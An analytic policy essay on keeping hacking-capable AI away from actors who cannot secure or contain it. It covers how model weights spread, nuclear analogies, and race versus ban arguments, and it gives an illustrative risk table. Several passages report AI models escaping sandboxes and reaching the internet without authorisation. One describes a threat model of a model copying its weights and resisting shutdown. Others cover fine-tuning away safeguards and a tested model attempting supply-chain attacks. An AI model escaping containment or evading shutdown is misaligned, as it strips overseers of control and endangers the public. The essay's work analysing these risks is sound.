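# Keeping cyber-superintelligence away from actors who cannot secure or contain it: the strategic case for non-proliferation of AI capabilities

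## What cyber-superintelligence means and how a dangerous capability spreads

Capability non-proliferation is an approach to AI policy that tries to limit how many actors, and which ones, have a given dangerous AI capability. The name comes from nuclear policy, where non-proliferation means keeping the number of states with atomic weapons small. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) warned that a wide spread of "capable AI hackers and virologists" would lower the barriers for rogue actors to cause a catastrophe. The concern about hacking became concrete in spring 2026, when the American developer Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so skilled at exploiting software flaws that the company did not plan to make it generally available, according to the law and policy journal Just Security. Some strategists conclude that keeping such systems out of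 places where they can be stolen or escape matters more than building them first.

Their case depends on what an AI model physically is. A trained model is a very large file of numbers, called weights, which the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes as parameters representing the strength of connections between nodes in a network. Training adjusts these numbers repeatedly until the model performs well. For the most advanced models, this takes an enormous amount of compute, the computing power used to train or run a model. Running the finished model takes far less. Anyone who copies the weights therefore has the model without paying to train it.

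### Cyber-superintelligence as a working term

Cyber-superintelligence means an AI system that plans and carries out attacks on computer systems better than the best human teams, and at far larger scale. The nearest published definition is in *Towards Cybersecurity Superintelligence* by Mayoral-Vilches, Rass and colleagues (2026), who acknowledge that no standard term exists. They use "Cybersecurity Superintelligence" for the point at which a machine surpasses the best humans in virtually every cyber discipline and industry sector, under real conditions such as partial information and an opponent who adapts. Their definition also covers defence and forensics, which the one above leaves out. Several of them work for Alias Robotics, a company that builds security AI, so their claim to be documenting the emergence of such a system needs independent support, but their definition is usable without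 it.

On their view, speed alone does not qualify as superintelligence, because a system that matches a human expert thousands of times faster still reasons like a human expert. That standard is sensible for a computer scientist but may be too high for a policymaker. Ten thousand competent intruders working at once could do damage that no elite team could manage, so the working term covers scale as well as skill.

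A machine can be superhuman in one field and useless elsewhere. The philosopher Nick Bostrom allowed for such "domain-specific" superintelligences, and *AI as IA* (2025) gives the chess computer Deep Blue and the game-playing program AlphaZero as examples. Unlike Deep Blue, which could only play chess, the models capable of Mythos-class hacking are general-purpose, and people also want them for ordinary work.

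### The steps of a cyber operation

*Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure* (Dubber and Lazar, 2025) goes through the seven stages of an attack in the Cyber Kill Chain, a model from the arms manufacturer Lockheed Martin. The intruder first learns which of the target's machines face the internet, who works there and what software they run. The intruder then finds a flaw, prepares code to exploit it, delivers that code and runs it. This usually gives access to one machine, often an unimportant one. Most of what remains is patient work inside the network. The intruder collects passwords and higher privileges, moves from machine to machine towards whatever is valuable, installs something that preserves access, and keeps a hidden channel open to the outside. The theft or destruction happens only after these steps.

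In 2025 Dubber and Lazar judged that specialised AI tools could already handle each stage alone or nearly so, except the last, which requires deciding how to use the access gained to an unfamiliar and untidy network. They thought a reliable way of joining the tools together was still missing. *How runaway AI agents could pose an existential threat to humanity*, in The Straits Times, reports that the security firm Check Point has since recorded attacks that AI executed autonomously, including one on nine Mexican government agencies that compromised some 400 million records. The attacker gave commercial AI tools their tasks and left them to work out the steps in between. Although a person still set the tasks, this comes close to joining the tools together in the way Dubber and Lazar had found missing.

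Removing people from every step of an attack would first change its economics. Skilled intruders are scarce, and tailoring an attack to one victim takes their time. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) attributes the popularity of ransomware to this shortage: criminals used the same generic extortion on everybody because customising it for each victim cost too much. An AI agent can read through a victim's documents, images and recordings, identify what is worth most, then repeat this for the next victim at little extra cost. The number of attacks someone can run at once then depends on compute, which money can buy, and hardly at all on recruitment. Defenders still patch software and respond to incidents at a human pace, and Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues expect this mismatch to become a bottleneck.

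It is less clear how much new skill AI would add. In February 2026, *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks* acknowledged that agents might not routinely discover zero-days (flaws still unknown to the software's maker) and said their advantage was performing whole attacks faster. Within months, the Council on Foreign Relations' *Six Reasons Claude Mythos Is an Inflection Point for AI* described engineers who woke to find that Mythos had produced "a complete, working exploit" overnight. For the spread of this capability, though, the labour that models supply may matter more than any new skill. A group with no hackers could use a model to run operations that now require a large and experienced staff.

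### Securing a model and containing it

Securing a model means stopping outsiders and insiders from stealing or misusing it. Containing a model means stopping it from acting outside the systems and tasks it was given. An insecure actor is a developer, company or state that cannot reliably do both.

Both failures have happened with Mythos. Anthropic gave access only to selected organisations, but security failed when at least one group got unauthorised access through one of the company's vendors, Just Security reports. Containment failed when the model got out of its sandbox (the sealed-off environment in which engineers had placed it), connected to the internet and posted details of how it had done so, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. OpenAI, Google and Meta have disclosed similar cases of models leaving their test environments and reaching the internet without authorisation,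 according to Minval Politika's Russian retelling of a *Foreign Affairs* article.

The vendor breach reportedly gave the intruders use of the model. Stealing a copy of the weights would have been worse, for reasons given in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025). Developers protect a dangerous model with deployment measures, which make it hard for users to misuse the model, and security measures, which are meant to prevent theft of the weights. A thief who gets past the security measures can often remove the deployment safeguards too, by fine-tuning the model (a short round of further training).

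Verma and Tkeshelashvili (2026), in *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, want policymakers to consider the risk of losing control of Mythos, whereas most commentary has focused on misuse. Non-proliferation has to address both risks, which are hard to separate in a hacking model. A sandbox is software, and such a model is good at finding flaws in software, so the skill that makes it worth stealing also makes it harder to contain. *The Closing Window* (2026) describes the extreme case, a model that can obtain computing resources, copy its own weights to new servers and adapt to attempts to shut it down. Some models like this might spread widely and do little harm, but a dangerous one would have proliferated without anyone acquiring it and could prove extraordinarily difficult to shut down.

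### Five routes to a new holder

Leaving aside cases where a model escapes, an actor without a dangerous capability can acquire it by developing it independently, stealing model weights, using an openly released model, distilling another model or paying for access. These routes differ most in what the actor must already have.

Independent development requires the most resources: large numbers of advanced chips, the electricity to run them, training data, and skilled engineers. It doesn't require taking anything from the first developer, so that developer's security cannot prevent it. Leaked know-how does reduce these requirements, which is why *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) lists the protection of algorithmic insights alongside that of model weights. Training also becomes cheaper over time, and *AI and Cheap Weapons*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, predicts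 that this will spread weapons-capable models even if nobody releases one. The essay compares them to cryptography, which governments controlled for its strategic value until cheap computing made it widely available. A developer may also produce the capability without wanting it, because improving a model for authorised security testing also improves it for unauthorised intrusion.

A thief can skip all of that by stealing the model's weights, which requires a way into the developer's systems, through hacking or an insider, and then enough hardware to run the model. The hardware is easier to obtain than it sounds. According to *The Closing Window*, it is very likely that a catastrophically dangerous model could run on a cluster of machines that no authority monitors, since frontier models are relatively small. Without the means to train it further, the stolen model will fall behind the original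 developer's newer ones, but it may still be enough for a single campaign of attacks.

If a model is released openly, the newcomer does not need the break-in either. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and alter with an internet connection and some owned or rented hardware. (Not all such models are open source, a disputed label that many would reserve for models whose training code and data are also public.) A developer who keeps the weights can cut off a customer, tighten the filters, watch for suspicious use or switch the system off, as *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) points out. Once the weights are published, the developer loses all of these powers over the published copies, and *Beyond the Binary* (2026) says that open-weight models come with "no undo button".

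Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another so that it acquires similar abilities. The developer needs a reasonably good model to start from, compute for the extra training, and a large supply of the stronger model's answers. The trained model may not acquire every ability of the stronger one, whose weights are never copied. Just Security partly attributes to distillation the fact that Chinese companies have repeatedly matched American frontier models within months. That interval is called the lag, the time between a capability's first appearance and its appearance in a follower's model or a freely available one.

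Paid access requires the least: an account, some money and, if the safeguards work, a way around them. The customer sends requests through an application programming interface (API), a channel through which programs communicate, and the weights stay on the developer's servers. Whether such a customer "possesses" the capability depends partly on how the word is defined. The attacker in the Mexican case had no model weights. But the developer can end a customer's access, and can also choose its customers, as Anthropic did with Project Glasswing, a consortium including Amazon, Apple, Microsoft and JPMorgan Chase that uses Mythos Preview to find and repair flaws. The aim is a defensive head start, a period in which defenders can use a capability before attackers have it.

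One of these routes can also lead to another. The Spectator Australia argues that the more widely Mythos circulates, the sooner competitors will distil it. A company that has distilled a model may then publish its own weights, which would let others obtain the capability without stealing it. One capable developer that releases openly can therefore undo the precautions of all the others who hold the same capability. Just Security reasonably concludes that restricting release "only buys time", but this leaves open how much time and what defenders could do with it.

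### Non-proliferation in nuclear policy

Nuclear strategists distinguish two kinds of proliferation. Horizontal proliferation is an increase in the number of states that have nuclear weapons, while vertical proliferation is the growth or improvement of existing arsenals. It is possible to oppose one and tolerate the other, as the nuclear powers often have.

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which opened for signature in 1968 and took effect in 1970, combines the two in a bargain. It recognises only five nuclear-weapon states, those that had built and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967: the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China. These states promise not to transfer nuclear weapons to anyone and not to help states without them to make any. All other members promise not to acquire them, and accept inspections by the International Atomic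 Energy Agency (IAEA) to verify that they are not diverting nuclear material to weapons. In return, they keep the right to peaceful nuclear energy and are promised the fullest possible exchange of equipment and knowledge. Every member, including the five, also promises to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament and an end to the arms race. There is still dispute over how well the bargain has held.

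Capability non-proliferation uses "proliferation" in the horizontal sense. It concerns who holds a capability and does not, by itself, limit what an approved holder may go on to build. Such a policy offers excluded actors no equivalent to the disarmament promise unless its designers add one.

Membership is also harder to define. The treaty could base its definition on a nuclear explosion, which is a public event with a date. No similar event marks when a model becomes dangerous, so developers and governments have to test models for danger and choose a capability threshold, a stated level of ability at which stricter safeguards or limits apply.

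### Weights compared with fissile material

Public figures readily compare AI to nuclear technology. According to Minval Politika, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei has likened the most powerful models to nuclear material that could be made into weapons, and OpenAI's Sam Altman often cites the International Atomic Energy Agency when asked how to regulate AI. The *Foreign Affairs* article on which that account is based casts doubt on the comparison, and the physical differences between AI models and nuclear material support that doubt.

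The largest difference between AI models and nuclear weapons is that models can be copied. Every additional bomb needs its own plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and *AI and Cheap Weapons* stresses that even free expert help leaves the costs of enrichment and heavy manufacturing in place. Another copy of a model costs next to nothing. A trillion weights stored at one byte each take up about a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary portable drive. IAEA inspectors check for missing nuclear material by comparing what should be in a plant with what they measure there, and they treat eight kilograms of plutonium as roughly the amount from which a bomb becomes possible. A similar check would not reveal that a model had been stolen, because copying it leaves the original in place.

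Weights are also hard to detect for the same reason. Fissile material gives off radiation, though shielding can hide it, and the plants that produce it are large industrial sites. Weights emit nothing and can be sent over a network. *The Closing Window* notes that even when only a limited group has received them, verifying that no further copies exist would be extremely difficult. Chips are a better match for the nuclear case because they are physical objects that have to be manufactured and shipped, and Hendrycks and colleagues compare AI chips with uranium. However, controlling chips mainly restricts training and does much less to stop someone from running a copy that has already got out. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* includes among its remedies a model that runs only on particular hardware, which would tie the weights to something an inspector could find.

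Civilian and military uses are harder to separate for AI than for nuclear technology. Most power reactors run on uranium enriched to between three and five per cent, whereas weapons typically use about ninety per cent, so a state can have nuclear electricity without having bomb material, and inspectors can measure the difference. Model weights have no comparable grades, because the same ability can find flaws for attackers and for owners who want to repair them, and the same model may also draft contracts and write payroll software. Private companies build these systems for profit and sell them across nearly the whole economy, while nuclear weapons have remained under tight state control. This makes the NPT's offer of peaceful technology in return for restraint harder to apply to AI. A supplier could preserve much of the civilian benefit by letting other countries use a model while keeping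 the weights, but those countries would have less than they would with a reactor on their own soil, since the supplier could cut off their access.

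## Stating the goal: keeping capabilities out of insecure hands, compared with winning the race

A non-proliferation policy has to specify who should be denied a capability, and why that matters more than who gets it first. Strategists disagree on these questions largely because they fear different things. Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection of expert papers, considered whether artificial general intelligence (AGI, usually meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people) would overturn the nuclear balance or would "primarily democratize destructive capabilities". Strategists who mainly fear domination by one hostile state have good reason to want a friendlier state to win the race, while the spread of destructive power, if that is the main fear, is a good reason to limit how many actors have the capability.

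### The premises of the non-proliferation argument

The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Some AI capabilities can do damage far beyond whoever holds them.
2. That damage can follow from theft or loss of control as well as from a holder's intent.
3. The weakest holder therefore sets the level of risk for everyone.
4. So policy should limit the number of insecure holders before it tries to maximise anyone's lead.

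The NotPetya malware shows how far damage from a cyberattack can spread. Russian military hackers released it in June 2017 through a Ukrainian accounting program, and it quickly reached companies around the world that had no part in the conflict between Russia and Ukraine, including the shipping line Maersk and the drug maker Merck. The White House later estimated the damage at about ten billion dollars.

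The same attack supports the claim that harm can begin with a holder who never intended it. NotPetya spread partly through EternalBlue, a tool for breaking into Windows computers that the US National Security Agency, one of the most secretive agencies in the world, had developed for its own use. A group called the Shadow Brokers obtained the tool and published it in April 2017. North Korean hackers used it a month later in WannaCry, ransomware that disrupted British hospitals, and the Russians used it in NotPetya a month after that. Microsoft had already issued a fix for the flaw that EternalBlue exploited, but a stolen model could keep looking for new flaws after each fix.

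Economists call a problem "weakest-link" when the least careful participant largely determines the outcome. For example, a dyke protects an island only if every landowner maintains their section. In a "best-shot" problem, such as finding a vaccine, only the most successful participant matters. Winning a race is a best-shot problem, but preventing thefts and escapes is closer to a weakest-link one, because one developer's excellent security doesn't make up for another's bad security.

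The clearest published statement of the goal is in *Superintelligence Strategy*, where Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang urged states to keep AI capabilities that could serve as weapons away from rogue actors. They proposed this non-proliferation policy alongside deterrence between great powers and competition in economic and military strength. A follow-up to their paper, *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI*, explains why rogue actors need separate treatment. Powerful states can deter one another, but nobody can reliably deter a terrorist group, so the remaining option is to deny it these capabilities. Great powers also have a common interest in doing so. The United States benefits when Russia keeps track of its own fissile material, and the follow-up predicts that powerful states will likewise want one another to keep track of their advanced chips.

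Great powers have more reason to cooperate on restricting some dangerous capabilities than others. In the podcast *Dan Hendrycks on National Security in the Age of Superintelligent AI* (Frazier, Hendrycks and Patja, 2025), Hendrycks said that expert-level virology would attract rogue actors far more than superpowers, because biological weapons are a "poor man's atom bomb" and add little to what superpowers already have. Superpowers therefore lose little by keeping that capability scarce. Cooperation on hacking is harder because every major intelligence agency wants more of that capability.

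Hendrycks and his co-authors made a narrower claim than the four steps above. They aimed non-proliferation at rogue states and non-state actors, and left the great powers to deter one another with threats of sabotage (MAIM). But the premises apply to any insecure holder, whatever its intentions, including a careless company in California or a badly secured state laboratory in China. Including such actors makes the goal more consistent, but much harder to reach because they can build the capability themselves.

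The conclusion also does not follow from the premises alone. Someone could accept all three and still think, as many supporters of the race do, that the best way to keep dangerous models out of insecure hands is for a responsible country to get far ahead and then impose rules on everyone else.

### The race argument

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made an influential early case for winning the race in *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. Once AI can do research, he expects billions of automated scientists and engineers to make a century of military progress in less than a decade. He argues that a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be as decisive as the American-led coalition's technological lead in the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army, but the coalition's technology was twenty to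 thirty years ahead. The coalition won the ground war in a hundred hours, with 292 dead, compared with 20,000 to 50,000 Iraqis.

Nuclear weapons might not protect the loser of the race. Better sensors could find submarines and mobile launchers, swarms of tiny drones could sabotage them, and automated factories could build thousands of interceptors for every missile. Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of only months could suffice if progress is fast enough, because the first superintelligent systems might shut down a rival's armed forces by hacking alone. Cyber-superintelligence would then be one of the first ways to turn a brief technical lead into lasting dominance. If a dictatorship got there first, its rule might never end, because a ruler with robotic police and soldiers would not have to fear a coup or uprising.

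The rest of his case concerns safety. A developer two months ahead cannot stop to check whether its system is under control, but one two years ahead can spend six months checking and still finish first. Aschenbrenner calls this cashing in part of the lead. He doubts that a treaty could provide the same time. The arms-control agreements of the 1980s left each superpower with thousands of warheads, so neither could gain much by cheating and building a few more. If a few months' lead in AI can be decisive, a secret crash programme becomes too tempting, and each side will expect the other to start one.

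Aschenbrenner also wants non-proliferation, but he thinks only a clear winner can establish it. He would therefore have the United States and its allies win first and negotiate afterwards. Once China and other adversaries saw that they could not catch up, the winners would promise not to interfere in their affairs and would share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence. In return, the losers would accept safety rules and a non-proliferation regime.

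American officials made a shorter version of this case in 2026. On 13 September, a day after Anthropic's Dario Amodei urged the industry to slow down, President Donald Trump told reporters that "whoever wins with AI wins" and that winning would help address the risks, according to AP's *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*. House Speaker Mike Johnson accepted the need for some guardrails but said that losing the American edge over China "would be a national security threat". Some advocates of American dominance also worry about AI capabilities spreading. Mahmood (2026), in *America Needs a Comprehensive National Security Strategy for Artificial Intelligence*, equates AI dominance with national security and describes releases of models with advanced hacking skills as "national security events".

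Aschenbrenner's argument depends on the length of the lead, and he concedes that two months would leave "no margin at all for safety". Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* estimates that the gap between the best American and Chinese models has shrunk from 12–14 months to two or three, even as Washington tightened its chip controls. If that is right, the American lead is already about as short as the one he warned about. The gap may be larger, because American companies now keep some of their strongest models from the public, and the popularity rankings that Asia Society also cites depend on price as well as ability. For hacking, CSIS's *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders* reports that most assessments put China slightly less than a year from matching the new American models, if it has not done so already. That would still be less than half the two-year lead Aschenbrenner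 wanted.

A longer lead might not settle the matter either. Asia Society argues that the race has no finish line because rivals can copy each advance, and notes that the American nuclear monopoly lasted only four years. In *The AI Trilemma* (2026), another podcast, Sebastian Mallaby of the Council on Foreign Relations suggests that the outcome may depend less on who builds the smartest model first than on which country puts AI to work across its economy. If he is right, months of delay at the frontier would harm a country less than the race argument implies. The delay would do the most harm if there were a sudden military breakthrough, which nobody can rule out.

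Nuclear history also gives Aschenbrenner less support than he claims. He calls the American approach to atomic weapons, an offer of peaceful technology backed by military power, "the only path that's been shown to work". But while the United States still had a monopoly on the bomb, the Soviet Union rejected its 1946 proposal for international control of atomic energy, the Baruch Plan, and tested its own bomb three years later. American power helped to uphold the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, but that treaty came two decades after the Soviet test, and American and Soviet diplomats negotiated its text together because both countries feared a further spread of the bomb.

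### An illustrative count of holders

A simple calculation shows how the number of holders and their quality affect the risk. The figures are illustrative, and nobody knows the real ones. Suppose that each holder of a dangerous model has a 5 per cent chance every year of a serious failure, such as an escape or a misuse that does great damage outside the organisation. Suppose also that these failures are independent, so one holder's failure does not change the chance of another's. The probability that one holder gets through the year safely is 0.95, and the probability that n holders all do is 0.95ⁿ, so the chance of at least one failure is 1 − 0.95ⁿ.

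| Holders (illustrative) | Chance of at least one serious failure in a year |
|---|---|
| Two at 5% | 9.75% |
| Five at 5% | 22.6% |
| Ten at 5% | 40.1% |
| Two at 5% and one at 30% | 36.8% |

One careless holder at 30 per cent adds about as much risk as seven careful ones. If the two careful holders in the last row halved their own risk, the total would fall only from 36.8 to 33.5 per cent. Removing the careless holder would bring it down to 9.75 per cent. This is what advocates mean when they claim that the weakest holder sets the risk, which is roughly true only when one holder is much worse than the rest. The group of ten has no weak member, yet it is the most dangerous in the table, so a policy that raised standards without limiting the number of holders could still fail.

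The risk of a failure grows with time, as it does with the number of holders. Two careful holders who keep their models for five years face a 40.1 per cent chance of at least one failure, the same as ten careful holders in a single year.

The assumption of independence is false, because developers share many of the same weaknesses. Hendrycks said in the podcast with Frazier and colleagues that one unknown flaw in Slack, the workplace messaging software, would let a spy read the internal discussions of xAI, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The big developers also buy from the same few suppliers, hire each other's staff and train their models in similar ways, so a mistake in a shared method could affect several models at once.

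The table assumes that failures are independent, so if holders share weaknesses, it overstates how often something goes wrong and understates how bad the worst year could be. If ten holders each had a 5 per cent yearly risk but always failed together, the chance of at least one failure in a year would be 5 per cent, not 40.1 per cent. But when a failure did occur, all ten would fail at once, leaving no unaffected developer to help with the defence. If one failure can cause another, for instance because an escaped model attacks other developers, each holder's own risk also rises with the number of holders.

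Theft from the leader matters even more, because it creates a new holder. Suppose, again for illustration, that a single leader has the usual 5 per cent risk and a 20 per cent chance of having its model stolen at the start of the year, and that the thief would have a 30 per cent chance of a serious failure. The total risk for the year is then 1 − 0.95 × (0.8 + 0.2 × 0.7), or 10.7 per cent, more than double the leader's own. Because the thief keeps the model, every year after a successful theft begins with two holders and a combined risk of 33.5 per cent, although an official list would still show only one holder.

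This arithmetic leaves out what supporters of the race fear most, which is that a dictatorship might deliberately use its model to dominate everyone else. If its security were excellent, that dictatorship would still count as a careful holder at 5 per cent. The calculation is a fair guide to accidents, thefts and reckless use, but it cannot show whether those dangers outweigh the danger of the wrong state winning.

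### Where the two goals agree and where they conflict

Protecting model weights serves both goals. Aschenbrenner wrote in 2024 that security at American laboratories was so poor that China could easily infiltrate them. He described two ways the United States could lose its lead as a result. China could steal the important algorithmic ideas, some of which a researcher could explain in an hour-long call, or it could steal the weights of a model able to do AI research and use that model to develop a successor. If China then took fewer precautions, it might overtake the United States. Someone who doesn't care about the lead would want the same security, to keep the weights from North Korea or a criminal gang.

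Both sides also support chip controls. *Tipping the Scales* (2025), a Center for a New American Security report on AI and cyber threats, recommends better information security at frontier developers and enough resources for the Bureau of Industry and Security, the American agency that enforces export controls. But the two sides have different reasons for wanting these controls. Supporters of the race want to hold China back. *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI* calls that aim "worth considering" but concentrates on stopping rogue states and non-state actors from acquiring large amounts of compute.

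Supporters of the two goals would respond differently if China offered an AI safety treaty in exchange for an end to export controls. In a New York Times opinion article summarised by The Wire China, Mallaby argued that American chip controls have failed and that the two countries should seek an agreement on AI safety, as Washington and Moscow did on nuclear weapons. Others have suggested giving up export controls to get such a treaty. A supporter of the race would see that as trading an advantage for a promise, while a supporter of non-proliferation might accept it if China kept track of its chips and secured its models in return.

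The two goals conflict most openly over speed. According to The Straits Times' *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, Amodei warned in his September essay that within six to twelve months AI might be able to coordinate swarms of agents powerful enough to take over the internet. He wanted companies to slow down together and let outsiders inspect their work. David Sacks, formerly Trump's adviser on AI, replied that this looked like "regulatory capture", meaning rules that protect established companies from newer rivals, and that any company frightened by its own models could slow down by itself. Sacks has a point that such rules could serve the companies' interests. But a company that slows down alone falls behind those that do not, which is why Amodei asked for coordination.

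Amodei wants to pursue both goals. As Kumari (2026) explains in *AI slow down*, he wants time for safeguards and independent evaluation without a halt to training, and he also wants democracies to stay ahead of China. How far he can have both depends on the size of their lead. Democracies with a two-year lead could delay by six months and stay ahead, but the same delay would lose them a three-month lead unless China slowed down as well.

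Supporters of American leadership disagree about open release. Jamison (2026), in *Beijing Wants to Lock Down AI. Washington Should Open It Up*, describes reports that China may restrict foreign access to its most advanced models. He thinks the United States should do the opposite and spread its technology so widely that the rest of the world comes to depend on it. Non-proliferation advocates would welcome China's restrictions, whatever Beijing's motives, at least for models that can hack. The two aims are partly compatible, because a country can sell access to its models abroad and publish the weights of its harmless ones while withholding the weights of the few that are dangerous. They unavoidably conflict when the model that foreign users most want is also the most capable of hacking.

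Another objection to restriction is that it will not work for long. The International Center for Law & Economics' *You Can't Export Control the Future* predicts that AI security will come to resemble "cybersecurity or fraud prevention" more than a non-proliferation regime. As capable models spread, it argues, hardening and monitoring the systems in use will matter more than keeping compute from adversaries. This approach is sensible for ordinary cybercrime, and banks can tolerate a steady rate of fraud because no single fraud ruins them. The comparison fails if one attack could disable a country's power grid, so the choice of approach depends on how much damage a single successful attack can do.

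A country that takes non-proliferation seriously may want to help its rival improve security. If the careless holder in the table cut its risk from 30 to 5 per cent, the total risk would fall from 36.8 to 14.3 per cent, a far bigger gain than the careful holders could achieve by perfecting their own defences. If the United States were only trying to win the race, helping China in this way would make little sense, because better Chinese security would protect Chinese advances and shut out American spies.

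The Nunn–Lugar programme, under which the United States paid from 1991 to secure and dismantle weapons of the collapsing Soviet Union, is an imperfect precedent for helping a rival with security, because Moscow had by then stopped competing. But such help need not speed a rival up, since advice on storing weights or vetting staff does not make a model more capable. University of Technology Sydney's *The US and China cannot slow the AI race* (2026) argues that Washington has a security interest in making the race safer even if it does not trust China, share frontier models with it or slow its own work. American and Chinese delegates who had met in a long-running unofficial dialogue laid some groundwork by writing Brookings' *AI risks from non-state actors* together, and both governments have reason to fear a terrorist group with a stolen model.

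### When the leader is the insecure actor

If a model can escape or be stolen, the country leading the race may be the most likely source of the capabilities that reach insecure actors. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a report on what a national effort to build superintelligence would require, judged that security at the leading American developers was far from adequate against a determined attack by a hostile state, because of insider threats and major gaps in digital and physical protection. Business Standard's *The canary in the AI coal mine*, an opinion article on the July 2026 breach in which OpenAI's models escaped a test environment, argues that a permanent race to build stronger models defeats its own purpose if China can imitate or steal every major American breakthrough.

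Aschenbrenner's reply is to lock down the laboratories and then race. But Hendrycks told Frazier that security able to withstand a superpower would take many years and would undermine American competitiveness, because laboratories might have to dismiss their Chinese researchers, demand security clearances and move staff to isolated sites. He also thought such security could make rivals more nervous. He noted that governments in the nuclear age sometimes chose openness instead, as with the Open Skies Treaty and its mutual inspection flights.

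If Hendrycks is right, racers cannot both move fast and keep what they build to themselves. His view also poses a problem for the more ambitious kind of non-proliferation. Security that China can always defeat may still stop criminals and small states, which is very valuable, but it would not stop a second great power from acquiring whatever the first one builds. The realistic aim would therefore be to keep the number of holders at two or three.

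Supporters of the race also reply that slowing the leader only lets someone less careful take first place. In the table's terms, delaying a holder at 5 per cent achieves little if a holder at 30 per cent arrives within a year regardless. The follower will slow down too if it relies on stealing or distilling the leader's models, but will carry on if it has its own chips, engineers and ideas. Ferguson (2026), in *The Strategic Logic of the AI Arms Race*, argues that China now has a strong, self-sustaining AI industry, although he attributes much of its rise to the failure of American export controls. China's progress probably comes from both sources, in which case an American delay would postpone a dangerous Chinese model without preventing it, and would be most useful if developers spent the time on security.

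### The argument for a universal ban

Some critics reject both goals because each allows somebody to build the dangerous system. Andrea Miotti, who founded the campaign group ControlAI, wants a prohibition on superintelligence that covers every company and state. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposes a treaty of this kind. The treaty would halt the advance of dangerous AI capabilities until development could proceed without risks such as human extinction, but people could keep using current, safe applications.

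The case for consistency is that dividing actors into secure and insecure makes sense only if some actor is secure. If no developer can contain a system that outwits its overseers, licensing the most responsible one only determines where the disaster starts. In the example above, even a single careful holder with a 5 per cent annual risk has a 40.1 per cent chance of a serious failure within ten years. A ban would also treat everyone alike, so excluded states would have less reason to complain that others were keeping a privilege for themselves, and nobody would need to rank governments by trustworthiness.

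Ferguson calls proposals for pauses and treaties "both unwise and unlikely to succeed", because they require universal compliance that outsiders can hardly verify. Software and training data are easy to hide, and open models and the chips to run them are already widespread. Aschenbrenner's worry about secret programmes applies especially under a pause or treaty, because a state that cheats can gain the most when everyone else has stopped.

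These difficulties are serious, but they do not clearly favour non-proliferation over a ban. Ferguson is nearly as gloomy about non-proliferation, for the same reasons. Enforcing either policy requires knowing where the large stocks of chips are and what their owners are training. A ban is easier to check in one respect, because any training run above the agreed limit is a violation, whereas non-proliferation inspectors must tell licensed runs from unlicensed ones and also judge each licence holder's security. The ban's greater problem is political, because it requires the strongest states to give up something they badly want. Non-proliferation mainly requires them to deny it to others, which they are usually glad to do.

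The claim that nobody can contain such a system also depends on which system is meant. It is quite plausible for a superintelligence that surpasses people at everything, and no developer has shown that it could contain one. It is too strong for the hacking models of 2026. Some escaped from their test environments, but developers also ran them for months and used them to repair software. Cyber-superintelligence falls somewhere in between, because it might be narrow enough to confine but is especially skilled at breaking out of computer systems.

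A government could therefore combine the two policies, banning the most general and powerful systems for everyone while keeping dangerous hacking models from insecure actors. Scher and colleagues would permit current, safe applications, so they too must distinguish between capabilities. A ban on further advances would not remove the hacking models that several companies already have, and someone would still have to decide who may keep them.

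## Choosing which capabilities to restrict and estimating how long a restriction can hold

Anyone who wants to keep dangerous hacking models away from actors who cannot secure them has to decide how much ability makes a model dangerous and estimate how long a restriction can last, because followers eventually build what the leader has. A low threshold covers abilities that many developers are about to reach, so a restriction based on it will stop working sooner than one that covers only the most advanced models.

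### OpenAI's High and Critical levels

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's own rules for models that could cause severe harm, has two levels for hacking. A model reaches the High level if it removes bottlenecks to large-scale cyber operations by automating either whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets or the discovery and exploitation of flaws that matter in practice.

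OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gives two ways for a model to reach the Critical level. It can find unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened real-world critical systems and write working exploits for them, all without human help. Or it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets, given only a broad goal. Hardened systems are ones whose owners have deliberately closed off the usual ways in. The High level therefore mostly concerns labour, while Critical also requires skill that few people have. Critical models need stronger safeguards during development as well as before release.

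OpenAI first released a model that it treated as High in February 2026. On 1 September it classified GPT-6 Astra as Critical, the first model to reach that level. Astra had scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, a test of writing exploits for known flaws. Some of those flaws might have appeared in its training data, so OpenAI built a new test from 20 serious flaws recently disclosed in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. While working on these, Astra found two other unreported flaws and used them in an attack. OpenAI's experts also tested it against a hardened browser and operating system. It broke out of the browser's sandbox and ran commands on the underlying machine, and it combined several flaws in the operating system to give an ordinary user account full control.

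Results from outside testing were more mixed. The security laboratory Irregular worked with OpenAI on a separate evaluation, and its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 86 of 226 challenges, compared with 34 for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. However, Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports that Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target and that neither model solved any of the seven hardest challenges.

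These results can both be right because "hardened" has no agreed meaning. OpenAI's definition requires success against "many" hardened systems, whereas the expert tests it described covered one browser and one operating system. OpenAI has not named either product because the flaws may still be unpatched, so outsiders cannot judge how well protected the targets were. It seems to have chosen caution in a doubtful case. A government that borrowed its definition would need to specify which protections make a target "hardened" and how many targets count as "many".

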